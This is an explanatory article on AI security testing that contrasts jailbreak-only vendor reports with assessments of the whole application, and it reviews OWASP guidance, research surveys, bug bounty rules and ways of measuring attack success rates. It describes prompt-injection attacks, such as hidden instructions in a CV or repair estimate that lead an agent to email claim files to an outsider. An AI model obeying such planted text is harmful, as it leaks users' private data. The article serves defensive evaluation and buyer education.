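# Jailbreak-only reports and system-level security testing of AI applications

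## What a jailbreak report tests and what an application assessment tests

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, a user might get working malware from a model by presenting the request as a scene in a play. Some companies that sell security assessments of AI products deliver little more than a list of such inputs. In a jailbreak-only report, every finding is a jailbreak that worked or failed, and the tester has not examined the software around the model. An application assessment tests the security of the whole deployed product: the model, code, data, user accounts, tools the model can operate, and underlying infrastructure.

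Help Net Security reported in *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. The phrase "jailbreak-only" appears in OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a buyer's guide from a non-profit foundation for software security.

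### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer gives its customers a chat assistant. A customer signs in, asks what has happened to her claim, and tells the assistant to email her the decision letter. Her request goes through eight stages before an answer appears on her screen. At each stage, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights and so need to be checked.

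The login is the boundary between the public internet and the insurer's account holders. Authentication establishes who a user or program is; here the customer enters a password and a code from her phone. Authorisation, which can fail even when authentication works, decides what that user may read or do. Here, she may open only her own claim.

Ordinary application code behind the login receives the message from the customer's browser. She controls everything the browser sends, so the second boundary is between that data and what the server trusts. If the code looks up any claim number it receives without checking whose claim it is, a customer can read a stranger's file by changing the number. This flaw, called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), can occur in applications that don't use AI.

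The code then builds the model's input by adding the customer's message after the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions in plain language (discuss claims, keep internal notes private). The developer intends a boundary between the company's instructions and the customer's words, but the model does not enforce one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security flaws in such applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this problem may never have a complete fix. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far.

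Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although the application meant it as data. The injection is direct when the user types it. For example, an insurer's customer might write a message that makes the assistant ignore the insurer's rules and print its internal notes.

Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The insurer's assistant, for example, might fetch the policy wording and the claim file before it explains a decision. One of the two boundaries at this stage is read access, which means the search component should return only documents that this customer may see. According to *AI security testing* in the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, a search component that returns forbidden text has failed even if the model then does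 not use it, because the data have already left the trust boundary.

The other boundary concerns who may write to the model's input. Anyone who can add text to a document that the application fetches can get text into that input. An injection that arrives through a document, web page, email or tool output is called indirect. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application. The recruiter's model reads the CV and follows the instruction, even though the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system. NIST points out that in many indirect injection attacks, the person harmed is the product's own user.

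Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and a jailbreak differs from other attacks mostly in its goal. NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct attack intended to get around restrictions on output. But a user can also attack directly to extract private information or manipulate tool calls, and an attacker can place a jailbreak inside a document.

At the fifth stage, the model reads all this and produces text. Its trained refusals operate here, between untrusted input and whatever acts on the output. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled output can do little harm.

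Some of that output is a tool call, a structured request from the model that makes software do something, such as send a particular letter to a particular address. An agent is an application in which a model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls. For example, the assistant looks up the claim, finds the letter, emails it and records that it did, with each result feeding into its next input. The boundary lies between the model's request and the powers of the software that receives it. David C measures the stakes by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the same tools. He therefore emphasizes safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

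The next components, the database and the email service, may act on the application's own credentials. Those credentials can give access to far more records than any one customer is allowed to see, so the code has to apply the customer's permissions here too. Email can also carry data outside the company. Data exfiltration is the movement of data to someone not entitled to it, for instance when an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger.

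Even displaying the answer crosses a boundary, because the browser turns text that an attacker may have influenced into links and images. NIST lists image rendering among the features attackers may be able to exploit to exfiltrate data.

### Red teaming, penetration test, scan and audit

The insurer can order at least four services to examine this path, and sellers use the names loosely.

A vulnerability scan is the quickest kind of security assessment. Software identifies the operating systems and programs on a machine and compares them with a database of known flaws. NIST explained in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that a scan finds surface vulnerabilities, which exist in isolation, but misses those that emerge only when an attacker combines several weaknesses. A scanner may rate each flaw in a group as low risk and leave the assessor "falsely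 confident". The client receives a list of the known flaws the scanner reported, including false alarms, often with advice on repair.

Penetration testers imitate attackers. They exploit suspected weaknesses to confirm them, then use the access they gain to look for more. Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses. At the insurer, a tester might find that an ordinary customer can upload a file, that the assistant retrieves it in other customers' sessions, and that the email tool accepts any recipient. Together, these seemingly minor weaknesses could leak claim files. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry includes tests of "the application as a whole" and of flaws between its components. The client receives a description of the vulnerabilities with a risk rating and guidance on how to fix them.

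NIST's *audit* entry defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far stated criteria are met. Its *security audit* entry describes a review of a system's records and activities, which may recommend changes to the system's controls. An auditor can establish, without attacking anything, that the insurer reviews access rights every quarter as its policy requires. The client receives a finding on each criterion and the evidence for it. A list of jailbreaks without stated criteria is not an audit in this sense, even if the vendor sells it as one.

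Model red teaming has the most confusing name. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives its history in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023). American military simulations in the Cold War used red for the enemy team, and security professionals adopted the term for people who try to break into a building or network. AI developers then borrowed it and narrowed its meaning. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up for a "red team" competition in which they used prompts to make eight language models misbehave. Ji observes that this kind of prompting is closer to stress testing than to an intrusion, though some large companies, including Google and NVIDIA, use the term for much broader work. When a vendor means the narrow version, the client receives a record of prompts and responses, with failure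 rates by type of harm.

The names for these tests vary by country and seller. The German security firm usd notes that people in German-speaking countries would commonly call the services in OWASP's buyer's guide pentests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends red teaming in *AI model scanning vs AI red teaming* to those who want to understand a model's behaviour, and treats "model scanning" as separate. The OWASP AI Exchange leaves conventional penetration testing out of its section on AI security testing because other guides cover it, but tells testers of agents to combine the two. A client who orders only AI testing will probably not get conventional penetration testing as well, so the name on the contract is a poor guide to scope.

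### The parts of a jailbreak-only report

A typical jailbreak-only report has five parts: a prompt set, a target endpoint, a judge, a table of success rates and an overall score.

The prompt set contains requests that the model should refuse, disguised in various ways. Testers can write their own prompts or take them from public collections such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench, both of which NIST lists. The target endpoint is the network address to which the testing software sends the prompts. The judge decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. It may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another AI model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), usually by category of harm or type of disguise. The ASR is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful under stated conditions. The score summarizes the table in one number.

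A CSET survey of 23 AI red-teaming tools and related resources found extensive automation. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, and more than half used an AI judge. None had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and the survey found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were. Some were benchmark-style tools, which run a fixed set of prompts and are convenient but cannot adapt to the system being tested. Such a run is structured more like a vulnerability scan than a penetration test, because it checks a list of known attacks one by one and does not look for ways to combine them.

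The endpoint determines how much of the request path the test covers. A vendor may send prompts either to the bare model through the model developer's interface or to the finished product's chat interface. The security firm djinn six, which offers tests of tool misuse as well as jailbreaks, advertises that its testing "interacts only with the inference endpoints you expose". This protects the client's production data, but it also means that the choice of endpoint limits what the tester can observe. For the insurer's assistant, a jailbreak-only test would cover the following.

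| Stage | Trust boundary | Prompts go to the bare model | Prompts go to the product's chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Public and account holders | No | The tester signs in, but does not attack the login |
| Application code | Browser data and server | No | The code runs; the tester varies only the message |
| System prompt | Developer and user | No, or only a copy | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Who may read, who may write | No | Retrieval may run; nobody plants a document or checks access rights |
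| Model | Untrusted input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call | Model's request and software's powers | No | A call may occur; the judge does not see it |
| Database and email | Application's credentials, records and outside world | No | Records may change; nobody looks |
| Displayed answer | Model's text and browser | Text only | Text only |

The last column is the more favourable case, in which testers attack the system's interface with the same prompts, tools and permissions as in production, so that the test includes the filters around the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends this approach, but it also advises testers to look for later effects, such as changed records or unwanted actions, because checking for these typically works better than scanning the model's output. If a judge reads only the reply, the assistant could email a claim file to the wrong person and answer with a harmless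 sentence, and the table would show a failed attack.

The prompts also represent only one kind of attacker. NIST separates query access, the ability to send messages to a model, from resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read. A jailbreak test simulates an attacker with query access. It also covers only one type of attacker goal, which NIST calls misuse enablement, and omits attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The 2026 edition of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026) ranks prompt injection first among the main risks to products that contain large language models, and jailbreaks relate mostly to that entry. The other nine include disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (too much power to act), weaknesses in the stores from which applications retrieve text, and improper handling of output, according to *OWASP updates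 top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (SC Media, 2026).

This matters less for some products. CSET's survey contrasts an office assistant that can read company data and send email with a general chatbot that might give false legal advice. The chatbot only talks to its users, so its main danger is what it writes, and testing its text covers much of the risk. The office assistant's danger is that it follows hidden instructions and sends the company's data to an attacker. The insurer's assistant is in the same category as the office assistant.

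Suppose an insurer's head of security receives a report in which 3 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded and the model scored 97 out of 100. She has to decide whether the company's AI assistant may read claim files and send email. The vendor can argue that the model operates the tools, so a model that resists manipulation protects everything behind it. Her own engineers can reply that nobody has tried to use the assistant to open another customer's claim. They disagree about what a buyer can conclude about a deployed product from a jailbreak report.

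## How AI security testing is practised and sold

OWASP wrote its guide for buyers like the insurer's head of security. The guide, published in early 2026, contrasts testing that reduces real risk with superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security, it is intended for security chiefs, architects and purchasing teams who have to choose a vendor under pressure.

### OWASP's advice to buyers

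OWASP sorts AI products into simple and advanced systems and expects different skills from the people who test each. Simple systems include customer chatbots, in-house assistants for HR or IT questions, and RAG systems connected to internal documents. Help Net Security reports that most companies' AI products are still in this class. These products can leak data through stored conversations, retrieved documents or weak access controls, so OWASP asks for more than a list of single prompts even at this level. Testers should hold conversations over many turns, pose as different kinds of user and attack the retrieval step. They should also repeat their attempts, since a model that refuses in one session may comply in the next.

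Advanced systems take actions, and OWASP includes among them agents that make tool calls, groups of agents that pass work to one another, and products built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Many keep a memory between sessions, where an attacker can plant an instruction that takes effect later. A tester who starts every conversation afresh will miss it. OWASP also wants vendors to look for privilege escalation, in which someone with few permissions gets the system to use greater ones. At the insurer, for example, a customer might persuade the chat assistant to use a payment tool meant only for claims managers.

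Several of OWASP's red flags describe vendors who sell jailbreak-only reports. These vendors present a stock library of jailbreaks as original work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or check only the model's output and never its tool calls or workflow steps. Most of the green flags are things a buyer can ask to see in a sample report, such as multi-turn tests that someone else could repeat and new findings specific to the client's product. OWASP also expects a person to verify every serious finding, and the report to explain how each flaw would affect the business.

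OWASP suggests several metrics for simple systems, including jailbreak success rate, the rate at which attacks get past filters, the frequency of invented answers and the severity of data leaks. For RAG systems it adds the reliability of retrieval under attack. For advanced systems the metrics include how often the product makes unsafe tool calls and how often one agent passes corrupted content to another. OWASP also warns buyers against scores whose makers do not explain how they rated severity or how to reproduce the result. The insurer's score of 97 out of 100 would mean little without that explanation.

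The German security firm usd reviewed the guide in February 2026 and found its division into simple and advanced systems too broad, because even a supposedly simple chatbot may process sensitive data, connect to internal software or trigger actions. The insurer's assistant, for example, looks like a customer chatbot with access to documents, which counts as a simple system, but it can also send email. A vendor who classified it as simple because of its chat interface would leave out the most important tests.

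usd also objects that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and that "AI red teaming" is too narrow a frame. AI features sit inside websites, mobile apps and back-end services, and usd says that the guide lacks a view of the whole system, including its data flows and authorisation models. If that is right, a vendor could meet OWASP's criteria and still never try changing the claim number in a request. usd sells penetration tests, so it gains when clients accept this argument, but the gap would be real whoever pointed it out.

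Buyers have a reason to accept narrower testing because it is cheaper. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the cost at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of every layer of the product. A purchasing manager who compares two quotes without comparing their scope will probably choose the cheaper one. Automated testing can also be very quick. The whole run in Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, a public test of an OpenAI model, took about half an hour on a laptop, excluding preparation and interpretation of the results. An application assessment can't be shortened in the same way, because somebody first has to learn how the client's product works.

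### Model testing in the research literature

Help Net Security does not say how many vendors sell jailbreak-only tests. The closest count is of research papers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, the older practice of simulating attacks on networks and software, and recorded which stages of an engagement each group covered.

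All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on the scope, the rules and the kind of attacker to imitate, or vulnerability analysis, in which testers work out which weaknesses are worth attacking. They also reported no scanning and no exploitation of conventional software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none of the 69 described an attack on an AI component. If the insurer hired one team of each kind, the AI team would test the model and the cyber team would test the login and the database. Possibly neither would trace an instruction from a planted document, through the model, to the email tool.

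The counts come from *What can GenAI red-teaming learn from cyber red-teaming?* (2025), a systematic review that six of the seven authors wrote with another colleague for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to a summary of the review by the security vendor Adversa AI, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 5 per cent examined the databases behind RAG systems, 1 per cent examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure that hosts a model. Only eight papers reported responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a developer about a flaw so that it can be fixed.

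These figures are second-hand and inconsistent. Adversa AI elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 per cent, but 93 of 99 is 94 per cent. It also equates direct prompt attacks with jailbreaks, which are only one kind of direct attack.

Research papers are also a poor sample of paid work. An academic who invents a jailbreak and tries it on a public model has no client, so there is no scope to negotiate and no network to scan. Those stages are absent from 99 papers partly because researchers don't find them worth publishing, and a vendor might do all of them and publish nothing. Still, the comparison shows that someone who learned AI red teaming from its literature would have found almost no instruction in testing a product.

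Tools are closer to commercial practice, since vendors can build services on the same open-source software that researchers use. Sinha and colleagues say that existing AI red-teaming tools are highly model-centric and ignore much of the software around a model in production. A well-known example is PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that automates attacks on AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that PyRIT does not natively model authorisation or the execution of tools. A tester can write a prompt that mentions an administrator's permissions, but those permissions are simulated, so the test does not show whether the real product would enforce them. PyRIT is extensible, so a skilled team can connect it to a real application and check permissions separately, but a team that runs it as supplied will mostly learn about the model's replies.

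CSET says that a security test can leave an organisation with a false sense of security if the testers' equipment does not match the organisation's priorities. It gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. A team with lockpicks can test the doors, but the lockpicks may hinder it if the bank is mainly worried that staff will let in a plausible stranger.

### The case for a separate discipline

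Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that real attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or through ordinary code, so a team that attacks only one of the two is not imitating them. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice in agreeing rules with clients, modelling particular attackers and reporting flaws, which AI testers would otherwise have to develop from scratch.

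The opposing view is that AI is fundamentally different from software, so each needs its own testers working on its own core problems. Some people who hold this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Others fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. They add that, in engineering, secure components can form an insecure system because of how they interact. The insurer's email service may work as designed and its model may refuse every harmful request in a test, yet together they could send a claim file to a stranger. They also note that a system can be secure despite insecure components if it has the right controls. For example, a model that sometimes follows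 injected instructions may do little damage if the email tool accepts only the customer's registered address.

The first half of the reply is weaker than the second. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues say that AI fails in new ways, that its failures are hard to explain, and that many of its flaws have no known fix, whereas programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code. These differences between AI and software vulnerabilities support the case for specialists. Sinha and colleagues also describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from language models. OpenAI fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented the repeat, but a reporting centre devoted to AI could have provided that coordination just as well as an existing cybersecurity body.

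The argument about interactions does not depend on the vulnerabilities being alike. It is also compatible with using specialists, provided that somebody tests the connections between their areas. A client could hire an AI specialist and a penetration tester under separate contracts and still get a good assessment if it made one of them responsible for the path from retrieved text to tool call. A jailbreak-only report does not cover that path.

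In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) describe red teaming as a critical thinking exercise in which a group questions the assumptions behind a plan. They argue that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models, and that current practice gives too little attention to how a model works inside an application. They propose that testers continue to probe the model while a broader group examines the whole system, from conception through data, design, deployment and maintenance to retirement.

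This goes well beyond a security test. At the first stage, the group would ask whether the insurer needs AI for this task, and at the last, what happens to stored conversations after the assistant is shut down. The design-stage questions are closer to those in an application assessment. They include how components might interact unexpectedly and how someone might intercept or manipulate the flow of data. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the plan requires organisational change and better tools. It also assumes that cybersecurity methods will transfer to AI, an assumption they say may not hold for systems that behave probabilistically.

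Majumdar works for Vijil, an AI security vendor, and for the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Firms like Vijil may benefit if clients want broader testing. The paper draws on earlier literature and contains no new measurements, so readers can judge its reasoning without relying on the authors' neutrality. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) take a similar view, describing AI red teaming at Microsoft as an attempt to go beyond model-level benchmarks.

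There are fewer academic critics than the number of papers suggests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* shares three authors with an earlier paper that questioned the practice, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which Majumdar and colleagues also cite. None of this work measured what share of paid assessments are jailbreak-only. Measuring this would require access to vendors' confidential reports and a rule for classifying those that add a few other checks to a long list of jailbreaks. OWASP's warning and the state of the tools make it plausible that jailbreak-only assessments are common, but neither provides a rate.

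### Reports marketed as audits

Some vendors publish tests of well-known models to advertise their services, and these show how the word "audit" can outgrow the work behind it. Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for managing AI risks, released four such reports in early 2025. Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* lists these results:

| Model | Date of audit | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe responses to all prompts |
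|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 February 2025 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 210 of 237 (89%) |
| Grok-3 | 25 February 2025 | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | Jailbreak prompts only |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 February 2025 | 37 of 37 (100%) | 237 of 237 (100%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 14 March 2025 | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 236 of 237 (99.6%) |

The 237 prompts consist of 37 jailbreaks, 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on sensitive subjects, according to Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025). DeepSeek R1 gave in to 25 of the 37 jailbreaks, yet 89 per cent of its responses were safe overall, because the other 200 prompts produced very few failures. With only 37 jailbreaks, each one changes the jailbreak score by 2.7 percentage points. In the single GPT-4.5 failure that Axios describes, the model took on the persona the tester had assigned and offered a friendly greeting. Holistic AI counted this as a successful jailbreak,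 although the quoted reply contains nothing harmful.

The Claude report is fair in several respects. Its title names jailbreaking and red teaming and identifies the model as the subject. Holistic AI discloses the number of prompts, says that people checked the automated judgements, and advises clients to keep monitoring the model. But it heads the method "A Comprehensive Security Evaluation" and tells enterprises that they can deploy Claude 3.7 "with confidence". The published method mentions no user accounts, retrieved documents or tools. A company could reasonably use the result to choose between models, but 37 jailbreak prompts offer little help in deciding whether to give the chosen model access to claim files. Holistic AI calls its Grok-3 report preliminary, yet still promises that it will help enterprises judge the model's readiness for use.

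Press coverage dropped more of the claim's limits. In *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2025) attributed the verdict in the headline, *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, to "an independent audit". Lazzaro does explain that the audit consisted of prompts, and cautions that security does not equal safety. The article also contains the best defence of narrow testing, from Zekun Wu, an engineer at Holistic AI, who says that the key danger is users coercing models into taking action and producing unsafe content, more than attacks on the network. Wu has a point about chatbots that only produce text, but the audit measured responses, so it could not show what a coerced model would do with access to tools.

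Other public tests have names that describe their contents more accurately. Promptfoo called its half-hour run on GPT-5.2 an initial assessment of trust and safety, listed the categories of prompt and reported that most targeted attacks succeeded in the weakest categories, including impersonation and harassment. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, has a broader title, but its summary describes the leaderboard as a ranking of models' safeguards. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These results matter to anyone worried about misuse of the models, but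 they do not show whether a product built on one of them checks its users' permissions.

An audit of a finished product can also test for something other than security. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) examined four consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as the public uses them. Its testers held multi-turn adversarial conversations and judged the products against categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. This is closer to NIST's definition of an audit than Holistic AI's reports are, because the criteria come from outside the testing organisation. But the audit covered harms from what chatbots tell people, so a good result would not show that a company's customer records are secure.

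Jailbreak tests can also lead a vendor to conclusions about the whole application. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May on Cisco's jailbreak tests of 15 models, several of which did much worse over a long conversation than on a single prompt. Cisco's researchers concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", into monitoring and the application's policies. Cisco sells a product for this purpose, but the conclusion follows from the results, because if persistence can defeat the model's refusals, something else has to limit the damage. SiliconANGLE adds that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance call for testing robustness against attack without specifying how many turns or which attack strategies to cover, so a buyer cannot rely on them to define the scope of a contract.

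The AI industry has recently begun to use "audit" in another sense. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring outside auditors. The commitment covers how the companies control their own work and does not provide for security tests of the applications their customers build.

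## What a list of successful jailbreaks can and cannot establish

A successful jailbreak shows that a particular input, under particular settings, got a model to produce output it should have refused to give. A security failure requires an attacker, an asset worth protecting, a trust boundary that the attacker crosses, and a consequence. A list of jailbreaks records only inputs and replies, so a reader has to look at the product around the model to tell whether any jailbreak on the list amounts to a security failure.

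### From a jailbreak to a security failure

In the first of two incidents at the insurer, a customer signs in and persuades the chat assistant to write an obscene poem about the company. The poem appears in her own session, and she has not seen anyone else's records. The insurer has lost nothing, though it might be embarrassed if she posts a screenshot.

In the second, an outsider sends the insurer a repair estimate that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the estimate while helping a customer, follows the instruction and emails her claim file to the outsider. The attacker is the outsider, the asset is the claim file, and the attack crosses the boundary between text the application fetched and the powers of the email tool. The harm is that the outsider gets the customer's medical details. The model may not have broken any content rule, since the application is meant to email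 claim files. A set of prompts designed to elicit forbidden text would probably not include this attack.

A jailbreak that produces working malware is a harder case, because the malware may harm someone. But the insurer's access controls are not meant to protect that person, and tightening them would not help. The insurer would need a safeguard against misuse that limits what its assistant writes.

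A jailbreak can also breach a product's security directly if the developers rely on the model's refusals to guard something. For example, they might put a database password in the system prompt and tell the model never to reveal it. Anyone who talks the model out of that instruction then has the password. The jailbreak exposes a mistake the developers made when they gave the model the password.

In their review of research on jailbreaking agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate an attack's entry vector from its objective. The entry vector may be a user's prompt, a retrieved document, the agent's memory, a tool's output or a message from another agent. The objective may be to bypass a safety policy, redirect the agent's task, steal data or cause an unauthorised action. The attack with the repair estimate enters through a document, and its objective is to steal data. Mia and colleagues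 count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, so this attack might not qualify.

### How AI companies classify jailbreaks in their bug bounties

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bug bounties, so they have had to decide whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google introduced in October 2025. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for vulnerabilities in AI systems. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety issues in March to complement its security bounty, and Anthropic last revised its security bounty policy in May 2026.

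| Company | Status of an ordinary jailbreak | Where else it can go | Examples of what qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Out of scope, as a content issue | Feedback tools in the product | Changing a victim's account or data; leaking sensitive data |
| Microsoft | Content issue, with no severity rating | Review of content issues, if in scope | Taking another user's data; acting on another user's behalf |
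| OpenAI | Out of scope | Private campaigns on particular harms | Hijacking a user's agent; reaching data without permission |
| Anthropic | Out of scope | Separate model safety bounty, or email | Flaws in infrastructure and code |

Microsoft rates prompt injections partly by their consequences. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft says its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pays only for flaws with one of those two ratings. The same technique can therefore earn a large reward or none, depending on what the attacker gains.

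Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products before October 2025, draw a similar line. They exclude jailbreaks that produce bad content "in your own session" but include injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. SecurityWeek reports that the newer programme excludes prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, but pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product. The exclusion and the payment are consistent if Google treats an injection as a content issue when it only changes the model's text.

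The companies disagree about some borderline cases. Microsoft does not regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but Google's earlier rules accepted it if the prompt contained sensitive information. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time, and it sends cases of unauthorised access to its security bounty, which now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, November 2026). Anthropic's security policy mentions ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user before running a command. Such a flaw lies between the model's request and the user's computer, so it counts as a security matter even though a model is involved.

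These rules are weaker evidence about how much harm jailbreaks do. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. Only the first reason is about security impact, and Brown and Jaycox still say that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". A company could exclude jailbreaks just to avoid having to pay for an endless supply of them.

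Still, none of these companies accepts an ordinary jailbreak by itself as proof of a security vulnerability. A vendor who lists a jailbreak as a critical vulnerability in a client's product should be able to name the asset at risk and the boundary that failed.

### Inferring insecurity from many jailbreaks

The insurer's head of security might receive a list of 200 successful jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks make her product insecure only if something valuable depends on the model's refusals.

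In one design, the assistant's tools run with the signed-in customer's permissions, and the email tool sends only to her registered address. Even a completely jailbroken assistant could then fetch only her own claim and send it only to her. In another design, the tools can read every claim, and the system prompt tells the model to look up only the current customer's. A single jailbreak might then expose the whole database. The vendor could report the same 200 jailbreaks in both cases, because the designs differ in their permissions, which nobody tested.

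The list does give the developers a reason to stop relying on refusals for access control, but one or two successful jailbreaks would be almost as good a reason as 200. NIST already recommends treating the model as untrusted, so the developers could have adopted the second design's fix before paying for any test. After that, the useful work is finding out what a manipulated model can access.

### Inferring security from few jailbreaks

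Concluding from failed jailbreaks that the application is secure is more dangerous, because the insurer may then connect the assistant to more data. If a customer can open a stranger's claim by changing the number in a request, the model's refusals won't prevent it, since the application may return the file without calling the model. An application can have this flaw, and most others outside the model, even if the model resists every jailbreak in the test.

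An agent can give a safe final reply after behaving unsafely at an earlier stage. Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreak attacks against agents built on two small open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and recorded unsafe behaviour in planning, memory and tool use as well as in the final reply. They found that attacks with a low success rate in the final reply could still cause severe problems at earlier stages. A defence might suppress an unsafe answer after the agent had already stored something harmful or misused a tool. The frequency of such failures may differ in larger commercial agents.

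There is a further difficulty with the word "few". The number of successful jailbreaks depends heavily on how the tester counted them.

### What changes an attack success rate

Testers can calculate an attack success rate (ASR) as a share of attempts or of harmful requests. The second method, common in research, counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and gets exactly one success on each, the ASR is 1 per cent of attempts and 100 per cent of requests.

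The choice of judge can change the result almost as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences between answers gave each reply a risk score. A larger language model judged whether the reply was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was.

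One attack translated the requests into less widely spoken languages. It succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases according to the keyword check, 62.7 per cent according to the classifier and 2.7 per cent according to the language model. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving an attacker any help.

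The keyword check often counted too many attacks as successful, but neither of the other two judges was consistently stricter than the other. The classifier found that an attack using nested fiction never succeeded, while the language model counted it as successful in 37.3 per cent of cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not have independent human labels for every reply, so they could not calculate each judge's error rate. A buyer who sees an attack success rate without a description of the judge cannot know whether it measures harmful help or only the absence of an apology.

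More attempts per request also raise an ASR that counts a request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

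They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. When they made each request 100 times, with the model's normal randomness, the language-model judge flagged at least one reply as successful for half the requests. Nguyen and colleagues got about 42 per cent in a check by hand, which they describe as informal. More attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, independently each time, has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 100.

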